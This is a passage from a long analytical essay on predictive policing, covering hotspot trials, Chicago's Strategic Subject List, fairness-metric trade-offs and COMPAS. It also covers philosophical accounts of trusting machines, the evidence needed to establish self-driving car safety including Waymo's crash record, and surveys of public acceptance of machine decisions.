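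Because of the random draw, the trial can show whether replacing an analyst with software changed who got arrested over those months, but not whether either map was fair. If the analysts were already sending police to minority neighbourhoods too often and the software did the same, the figures would not differ. A feedback loop would also be hard to detect, because both maps drew on the same police records and any growing imbalance would affect both. The researchers had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, though they think it unlikely that these rose while arrests did not.

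They defend the extra arrests in the boxes as a result of more accurate forecasts. That may clear the officers of treating people differently there, but it is a weaker defense of the extra police attention to innocent residents. Most of the software's boxes stayed in place for a month, so the same blocks kept getting that attention.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of records. The Los Angeles model used records of burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply the method to arrests or to offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

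The loop can even reverse, depending on the kind of record used. If a patrol scares off burglars, victims report fewer burglaries and the box moves down the list, whereas if a patrol searches people for drugs, it finds more drugs and the box moves up. A police force can therefore limit the loop by keeping drug finds and similar offences out of the data, or at least by correcting for how often its officers visited each place.

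Victims' reports also have gaps. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of American crime surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims had reported only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Non-white victims were less likely to report than white ones. Another study Isaac cites found that people reported a larger share of thefts in cities with more officers, so reports may depend partly on where police patrol.

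People may also stop calling the police because of what officers have done. After Milwaukee officers beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. A program that learned from those calls would have ranked the neighbourhoods as safer than they were, and residents would have lost protection because they no longer trusted the police.

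## Predicting who will offend

In 2012 the Chicago police began scoring individuals to identify those most likely to be involved in gun violence, so that somebody could intervene before it happened. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models for this Strategic Subject List, helped by $3.8 million in federal grants.

### How Chicago scored people

The first version predicted only who would become a homicide victim. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a model with two inputs. One was the number of homicide victims police had previously arrested with the person. The other was the number police had arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. If police arrest two teenagers for breaking into a car and one of them is killed a year later, the survivor's score rises even if he has done nothing in the meantime.

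Police headquarters planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district, plus everyone with the maximum score. Staff then revised the names using their own information. The list sent to district commanders in March 2013 had 426 people on it.

Later versions predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the fifth version, which included a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and any gang affiliation. The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people, but not gunshot victims with no arrest record.

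A high score could lead the police to visit someone with an offer of social services, but it could also help to single that person out for tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. Every officer could look up the scores, but few had been trained in what they meant. One commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while 16% were confirmed members according to the department's own data. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, and the police shut the programme down in November 2019.

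### What the first list achieved

Saunders and her colleagues at RAND followed the 426 people for a year. The police would not choose names at random, but the researchers could compare the listed people with others who had high scores and had stayed off the list. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and earlier contact with police, then adjusted for the remaining differences in risk.

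The list had no detectable protective effect. People on it were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides fell across the city, but they had started falling before the list came out.

After the adjustments, Saunders and colleagues did find that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is fragile because it rests on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. The other four outcomes the researchers tested did not differ significantly between the groups.

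The police's explanation was that they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. If so, they were finding suspects with a program built to identify likely victims. The researchers doubted that the list had provoked extra shootings, but they could not rule it out because four of the nine arrests had no shooting date on record.

The pilot was a poor test of whether prediction could protect people, because commanders had almost no guidance on what to do with the list. Most told their officers to visit people on the list or talk to them if they happened to see them. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

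The predictions were also weak. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Those three were 0.7% of the people on it, a far higher rate than among Chicagoans in general, but the forecast was wrong about the other 423. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But by the time RAND published its evaluation of version one, the police were using version five, and nobody had evaluated the versions in between.

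### Judging people by their own conduct

One moral objection to acting on these scores would apply even if they were accurate:

1. The state may treat someone as a suspect only because of that person's own conduct.
2. A score reports how often people who resemble him went on to offend.
3. So police who treat him as a suspect because of his score burden him for what other people did.
4. Therefore they wrong him.

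The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, agrees with the second premise. Some inputs do reflect a person's own acts, as when a man is arrested for carrying a gun he really had. But how much the arrest raises his score depends on what other people with similar arrests went on to do.

One reply is that all evidence is partly statistical. A fingerprint counts against a burglar only because examiners have found that different people's prints seldom match. This is true, but the print is on the window because the burglar touched it, whereas a suspect's risk score would be the same whether or not he had gone near the house. The objection should therefore be limited to using general knowledge without any trace of what the person did, since police may use such knowledge to interpret traces. Jorgensen adds that a belief based only on statistics is easily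 overturned by one more fact about the person, which makes it a poor basis for harming him.

Another reply is that an officer's hunch generalises too. An officer who stops a young man because he looks like an offender is relying on a sample that nobody has recorded or checked. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) also cites research showing that statistical tools tend to predict better than professionals do. This reply is a good argument against hunches, but it would support the score only if the score replaced them, and officers usually have both. Jorgensen warns that if a high score is enough to justify acting against someone, but officers may also act without one, the program's biases are added to the officers' own.

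The first premise is harder to make precise. Treating someone as an individual cannot just mean tailoring the decision to him, because a program that uses a hundred variables does that better than an officer who glances at him. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen thinks this is part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why using scores to sentence people already convicted could be wrong.

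She proposes that the right is a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. Crimes by some people do not justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. Prediction is permissible in principle, on three conditions:

- people can deliberately avoid having the features that raise their score;
- they can find out which features count;
- any extra burden they cannot avoid is outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear it.

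Chicago's list did badly on all three. It relied on factors people can't control, such as their age and whether someone had killed a person they were once arrested with. The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of the list only after a long legal battle, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The pilot increased listed people's contact with police without making them measurably safer.

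Other tools have similar problems with the first condition. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) notes that parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise an offender's score. Jorgensen would also exclude neighbourhood, income, education and previous police contact. She doubts that the remaining factors would predict street crime well enough to be worth using.

Jorgensen argues that publishing a predictor does no harm, even if criminals then try to avoid it, as long as it is closely tied to the crime. If police watch for large purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs, would-be bombers who avoid buying it will find it harder to make one.

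She is more hopeful about predicting financial crime, which tends to have more victims per offence and wealthier suspects, for whom extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance. But an investigator who flags a trader for resembling past fraudsters is also relying on other people's conduct. If the light burden can make that acceptable, the original argument is too broad. Whether a score is enough to justify police action depends on what the action is.

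Duncan Purves argues that even accurate and unbiased forecasts can be unfair. If they concentrate police attention on black communities, innocent residents there face more mistaken searches and arrests. Defenders of profiling reply that the same communities gain most when crime falls. Purves answers that police cannot justify their actions by citing a benefit to someone who has validly refused it. For example, if a pacifist doesn't want his attacker shot, a rescuer cannot justify the shooting by saying that it saved the pacifist's life.

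The benefits to residents who want the police there still count, and these residents may be the majority. In a Gallup poll, 81% of black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. A patrol covers everyone on a street, whether they want it or not. There is less excuse for ignoring refusals when a program lists individuals, because someone can ask each of them.

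### Why fairness measures conflict

Scores can also be unfair between groups, and the best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, because the quantities are linked:

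FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-offenders whom the program flags as high risk.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who offend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who offend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of offenders whom the program fails to flag.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 3,000 people with different base rates.

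| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Offenders | 1,200 | 600 |
| Offenders flagged | 840 | 420 |
| Non-offenders | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 560 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 12% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged go on to offend. But group A has more offenders, so more of its people are flagged, including more who won't offend. Because group A also has fewer non-offenders, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

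The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to match group B's, but group A's PPV or FNR would then have to change. If they kept the PPV at 0.6, the program would miss about 74% of group A's offenders. If they kept the FNR at 0.3 instead, 80% of flags would be correct in group A but only 60% in group B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

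People who side with ProPublica want equal error rates. They argue that someone who will not offend should face the same risk of a false alarm whatever his race. Those who side with Northpointe want equal predictive value, so that a judge or officer can interpret a score the same way for everyone.

Which inequality matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to five extra police stops a year, the average non-offender gets about 1.6 extra stops in group A and 0.6 in group B. These stops fall on innocent people, so the false positive rate seems the more important measure here. If a flag leads to a job offer, the people with the strongest complaint are those the program missed, and in this example it misses 30% in both groups. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties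 have little clear connection with how people fare, so critics should examine the organisations that use it.

The base rates may be wrong, because the data record arrests and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose half of each group in the example offends, but police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 40% in group B. The records would then show base rates of 40% and 20%, as in the table, although the groups offend at the same rate. A real difference in offending could produce the same records, and nobody could tell from the arrests alone which explanation was right. Chicago's data also counted arrests that ended in acquittal or without charges. Feedback loops can add to the distortion if police watch people with high scores more closely.

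In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) avoid part of this problem by predicting who will be shot. They argue that records of gunshot victims are likely to be similarly complete for every group, whereas many shootings never lead to an arrest. Using police records on almost 644,000 people in Chicago, they identified 500 at especially high risk, and almost 17% of them were shot within 18 months. On average, the predictions were accurate for each race, sex and age group.

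The method still depends on police contact to find people. It produced a prediction for 78% of the black men who were shot, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A city that used it to offer help would miss many of those other victims.

### What a score can justify

Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter little when the response is inexpensive and harmless, but a great deal when it is invasive. An offer of help is therefore the easiest response to defend. Heller and colleagues calculate that a service that halved the risk for the 500 people they ranked highest would be worth up to $190,900 per person. The 83% who might not have needed it would have lost nothing by receiving the offer.

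*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* describes a Chicago trial that offered men an 18-month job combined with therapy. An algorithm identified some of the men, and people referred others. Both methods reached men in real danger, since the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. The programme was voluntary, and only 55% of the men in the treatment group started it.

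Help may be harder to refuse when the police offer it. Chicago's scores led to home visits about social services, but according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, people who received these visits could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Someone visited only because of a high score could therefore end up worse off for having been offered help.

Extra surveillance needs a stronger justification because the person can't decline it and may never find out about it. A score might reasonably prompt an officer to check for current evidence of a threat. If she finds none, there is little justification for continued surveillance, and the Chicago pilot gives no reason to think it would protect the person.

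Police need grounds to suspect someone of a crime at the time they stop him, but a risk score covers many months. Even if 29% of the highest-scoring people are involved in gun violence over 18 months, the chance that one of them is involved on any given day is roughly 1 in 1,900, and that figure includes victims. An officer who sees a man on the list adjust something heavy in his waistband may have grounds for a stop, but she would have much the same grounds if he were not on the list.

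An arrest requires evidence that a person committed a particular crime, and a forecast can't provide that. Detectives may still look for leads in a list of people with high risk scores, as Chicago detectives apparently did, and arrest someone once they have evidence against him. But if they always start with the list, they are less likely to find evidence against people who aren't on it, and each arrest can raise a listed person's score further.

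## When trust in such a system is justified

People say they trust a shelf to hold their books and a friend to feed their cat, but most philosophers would say they rely on the shelf and trust the friend. They can reasonably resent a friend who forgets the cat, because she knew they were counting on her, whereas they may be annoyed if the shelf collapses but it would be odd to resent it. A driverless car seems to belong with the shelf, yet it makes decisions that people used to leave to a taxi driver.

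### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Someone who trusts depends on another's goodwill, while someone who merely relies may depend on habit, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he didn't keep his routine for their sake. People can go on relying after trust has gone. If someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may keep buying there because they expect the new security guards to deter poisoners.

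Baier also thinks that people trust someone with a particular thing and leave that person some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, even if he meant well.

Karen Jones and Russell Hardin explain differently why the friend should have fed the cat. Jones at first appealed to the friend's goodwill and to the expectation that she would be moved by the thought that someone was counting on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Jones later dropped goodwill because a definition of it broad enough to cover every case would mean little more than "some positive motive". On her later view, a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act. Hardin appeals to self-interest, arguing that the friend makes some of the cat owner's interests her own because she wants to keep the friendship.

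The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's view with the case of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. They can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

Hardin's account suits a robotaxi company and its passengers fairly well, since the company wants them to ride again. It gives a cyclist less reason to trust the company, because she isn't a customer. It gives residents even less reason to trust the police, because a police force doesn't lose residents when they think badly of it. Residents need something closer to what Jones describes, where officers protect people because those people depend on them.

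### Whether anyone can trust a machine

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is a mistake:

1. Trusting someone means relying on them and expecting a certain motive, either goodwill or a commitment for which they can answer.
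2. An AI system feels nothing, so it cannot act from goodwill.
3. Nobody can hold it morally responsible, so it cannot have a commitment of that kind.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

Some theorists define trust as only a prediction that someone will perform. By that definition, people could trust AI, but they could also trust the sexist employer, and Ryan regards this kind of trust as only reliance.

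The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines asking a robot chauffeur to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no choice.

Ryan also has a practical worry that people who think of the car as the thing they trusted may blame it, rather than the manufacturer, when it crashes, and that the manufacturer would welcome this.

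The steps about feelings and responsibility are plausible for today's cars and crime maps. The first step is more open to dispute, because it depends on what "trust" means. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that requires no motive. To trust something in this way is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable, as a climber does with her rope. A man crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because he tests every step. When ground that people did trust gives way, as in an earthquake, they speak of betrayal. Nguyen compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own memory. In both cases, something a person had treated as part of how she functions has failed.

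Ryan would call this misplaced trust, as he does when the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposes something similar. But he and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to, because Nguyen doesn't think that ropes have obligations and offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind Baier described. Ryan can accept that passengers stop thinking about the car, but neither definition establishes whether they should.

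Nguyen's account of trust helps distinguish between uses of these systems. The driver of a level 2 car is supposed to rely on the software while checking it constantly, and so is a police commander using a crime map. A robotaxi passenger has nothing useful to check once the car is moving, so she has to question the system before she gets in.

Another reply is that people who say they trust a machine really trust the people who made it. Ryan accepts this kind of trust. In his example, users rely on eBay's website but trust the company to deal with fraud. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the makers of some learning systems don't fully understand them.

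A well-meaning maker isn't enough to justify trust in a self-driving car, but passengers still need one. Unlike a climber, who can inspect her rope, a passenger can't inspect driving software, and a company can change it overnight. Most of what she knows about the car's reliability therefore comes from people she has to trust to report it.

### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." She rejects more trust as a goal, though companies and governments often treat low public trust as the problem to solve. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

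Justified trust requires some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", according to *O'Neill 1*, a case study from the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. *A Point of View* gives the example of a parent who might trust a teacher to teach maths but not to drive the school minibus. It therefore makes more sense to ask what evidence would justify relying on a particular company's self-driving car for a particular kind of trip than to ask whether people should trust self-driving cars in general.

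### How many miles are enough

The obvious evidence is a long drive without a serious crash. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculate how long it would have to be. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of completing one mile without a death would be R = 0.9999999891, and its chance of completing n miles would be Rⁿ. The confidence C that a car with n death-free miles is no more dangerous than this is:

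C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891)). Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and cars with the same death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

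Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To have a good chance of proving that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, a company would need 11 billion miles. If they cause half as many, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion. In June 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 11 billion would take over 50 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% reduction in reported injuries.

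Kalra and Paddock conclude that no company can prove its cars safe by test-driving alone before it sells them. They recommend adding simulations and pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by one of the researchers who later reworked the problem, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Engineers have already tested the design, and the miles add to that evidence. Suppose the earlier tests make an engineer 80% sure that a car causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, and she thinks it otherwise causes twice as many. After 100 million miles without a death, she should be about 97% sure. A sceptic who started at 20% should be only 66% sure after the same miles. The mileage is public, but the early tests usually belong to the company, so the difference between the engineer's confidence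 and the sceptic's depends largely on whether the sceptic believes the company about those tests.

This approach also assumes that nothing important has changed since the miles were driven. The same researcher complains that people still claim high levels of safety based on seriously inadequate evidence.

Demanding too much evidence can also do harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* considers a scenario in which cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they would have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. But by Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes 10% fewer deaths, so nobody could know at launch whether the cars were slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. The lives that could be saved are a good reason to accept some uncertainty,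 provided that regulators can withdraw the cars if they prove more dangerous.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the longest driverless record with a published comparison to human drivers. Its latest figures, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The other rows below count crashes in which anyone was hurt, and all of them count crashes regardless of fault.

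| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which implies a true reduction of about 85% to 99% from the 58 expected crashes. The count could also be slightly low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. Two missing crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

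The interval accounts for chance but not for a bad comparison, and making a fair comparison is most of the difficulty. Waymo's researchers use police crash records and traffic data from the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but counts against both drivers. Comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

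People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, by a federal estimate, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. That study covered 56.7 million miles, so its reviewers checked the method but not the latest numbers. Outsiders can still repeat the calculation, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government and publishes the data behind its results.

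Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute said in Waymo's own announcement that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons, and that the consistency between cities supports its conclusions. Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

They are right to want them, but an ordinary error in the benchmark would not overturn the main result. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, Waymo's cars would still do better than human drivers unless Waymo had overstated human drivers' serious crashes more than sixfold.

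However, Waymo goes too far in announcing that at least 841 people avoided injuries. That figure is the number of injury crashes average drivers would have had over the same miles, minus Waymo's own. The calculation assumes that somebody would have driven all those miles anyway, but some passengers might have taken a bus.

The right human benchmark also depends on who is deciding. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures Kalra and Paddock cite. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should use the average for all drivers, because drunk drivers are among the people the cars might replace. A sober, careful mother deciding whether to drive her son to school or send him by robotaxi should compare the car with herself. Waymo says it can't calculate crash rates for unimpaired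 drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

### How far the record extends

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but its main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it has almost passed. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths also includes freeways and country roads, so it is the wrong one for city streets.

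In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and an equally dangerous car would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none. A resident of Atlanta therefore has to rely mostly on results from other cities, which is more reasonable the more similar the streets are. By July 2026 Waymo was open to the public in more than ten cities, twice as many as its published comparison covers.

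None of those five areas gets much snow. The cars also stay on roads that Waymo has already mapped, and they can contact remote staff for help in confusing situations. The record therefore reflects the cars, maps and staff together, and another company could not claim it just by buying the same cars.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones in 2026. Someone who had read only the 95% figure might have expected the cars to handle a closed lane equally well. A regulator could allow them on city streets and ban them from freeways without being inconsistent, because the evidence for the two is different.

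The figures also combine every version of the software since the driverless service began. Waymo says that separating the versions would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it reviews each new version before release. That is sensible, but the passenger rides with the current version, whose record may be short. Nguyen has the same worry about Google Search, which can change without its users noticing. He calls people technologically gullible if they build every new device into their lives without considering what they are letting in. A passenger who looked up Waymo's record last year and hasn't thought about it since isn't gullible in that way, but she is relying more on the company's reviews than on the record.

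### Why crime forecasts have no such record

To publish a similar page for its crime-prediction program, a police force would need a count of errors, a measure of use (like miles driven) to divide that count by, and a human benchmark.

Errors in predictive policing are hard to count, because police never learn of many crimes and a patrol can prevent the crime that would have proved a forecast right. A robotaxi's route may affect the traffic around it, but it doesn't erase the evidence of its crashes. Randomised trials solve only part of the policing problem, since they measure the combined effect of forecasts and patrols and still depend on recorded crime.

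People also disagree about what a predictive policing program is for. With self-driving cars, almost everyone wants fewer serious injuries, even if they argue about how to share out the remaining danger. A police commander might judge a policing program by the number of burglaries, while a young man who lives in an area it ranks as high-risk might judge it by how often officers search him and find nothing. If a program cut burglaries by 5% but doubled the number of fruitless searches, whether it had succeeded would depend on how many such searches a prevented burglary is worth, a judgment nobody can make from data alone.

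The people who choose a predictive policing program rarely suffer from its mistakes. A police chief gets the credit if burglaries fall, and officers are unlikely to stop him because of a forecast, so his satisfaction with the program is poor evidence that it treats residents well. Residents could judge that better, but they usually don't have the data. A robotaxi passenger, by contrast, shares the danger of a crash with the people around her, so her willingness to ride again is at least some evidence that the service works for her.

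O'Neill's three qualities of competence, honesty and reliability are a fair guide to what a police force would have to show. A trial comparing the program with a simple count of past crimes would test its competence. Honesty would mean publishing the program's inputs and the number of stops that found nothing. Reliability would require testing the version in use, which Chicago failed to do with its list.

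The Pittsburgh trial already gives a similar city reason to use a year's crime totals to decide where officers should walk, but not whom to search, because nobody tested that use. For both burglary maps and robotaxis in Phoenix, a good average record can justify relying on a system for one task in one place without justifying it for other tasks or places.

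## What the public accepts

Few people may want to ride in self-driving cars, even in a city with good evidence that the cars are safe. Psychologists have used mostly online experiments to study which decisions people will let machines make, and the answers depend heavily on what participants are given to compare.

### Machines that make life-and-death decisions

Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies in the United States and Canada. In most of them, some participants read about a person making a decision and others read about a computer making it. They then rated how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide, from 1 to 5:

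| Decision | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which the patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Risky surgery, in which the patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery story, a boy has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants rated the doctor above the computer even when they knew the operation had worked, so they weren't only worried that the computer would choose badly.

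Bigman and Gray think part of the reason is that people don't see machines as having minds. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 on ability to think and 1.20 on ability to feel, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human parole board. These ratings statistically accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability between the two, and thinking mattered more than feeling.

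This is only a correlation. People who dislike computer decisions for some other reason might also rate computers as mindless. When Bigman and Gray gave the surgery computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, its acceptability hardly changed. That was a weak test, because participants still thought the computer felt very little, and some may have found an emotional machine unnerving.

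People accepted the machine more readily when it had a smaller role. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. This suggests that a crime map should be fairly acceptable, since it only advises the police. But a commander who forwards the map's list without reading it removes the human decision that made it acceptable.

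A better record also helped, but only when people could compare it with the doctor's. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer succeeded 95% of the time. When each participant read about only the doctor or only the computer, the success rate made no significant difference. So a company that wants to persuade people with its safety record should probably present it next to that of human drivers.

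None of the nine studies included a decision without moral stakes, so the aversion to machines making decisions may not be specific to morality. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 8% of people said they would trust mortgage advice from an AI program and 9% said they would trust their horoscope for investment advice.

### The car that other people should buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that might have to sacrifice a passenger. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

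Participants mostly kept to this view even when they imagined a family member in the car with them, but they didn't want to buy such a car. They rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

In another survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Programming that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when participants judged its morality and 50 when they considered it for other people's cars, but 33 when they considered it for their own.

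This is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making the selfish choice but everyone is worse off if they all make it. The table shows how this could work, using invented figures for one buyer's yearly risk of death, per million, in such crashes:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 5 | 9 |
| Her car protects its passengers | 4 | 8 |

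A buyer lowers her own risk by 1 if she chooses the protective car, whatever other people drive. But if every buyer does the same, each faces a risk of 8 instead of 5. In PBS's *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says*, Bonnefon compared the situation to paying taxes. It's great if everyone pays, he said, but "it's not bad either if everybody but myself paid the taxes".

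Governments usually deal with social dilemmas by making the better choice compulsory. Participants disliked that idea too, and their median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. The law could therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would save another 20. If the rule put off one buyer in 20, the lost sales would lead to about 50 more deaths, outweighing the 20 lives saved.

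This danger is probably smaller than the surveys suggest, because the question about buying a car came just after a description of a crash in which it would kill its owner. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they were measuring opinion on a very new public issue, and that opinion might change. The European Union's ban on putting a car's occupants first is milder than a rule requiring the car to sacrifice them, and few customers are likely to think of such rules when they order a taxi.

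The conflict of interest doesn't depend on dramatic crashes. In a later chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues imagine two models of car, one that kills two pedestrians for every passenger who dies and another that kills seven. Many buyers might choose the second. The researchers point out that many regulators have already faced a similar choice and banned "killer grilles", the metal bars on the front of some cars, because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

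### How much safer than a human driver

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving taxi, and half about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. RAND's scenario in which early adoption saves over a million lives starts with cars that safe.

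Participants were also more willing to accept a human driver than an equally safe self-driving car when both avoided 75% or 90% of accidents.

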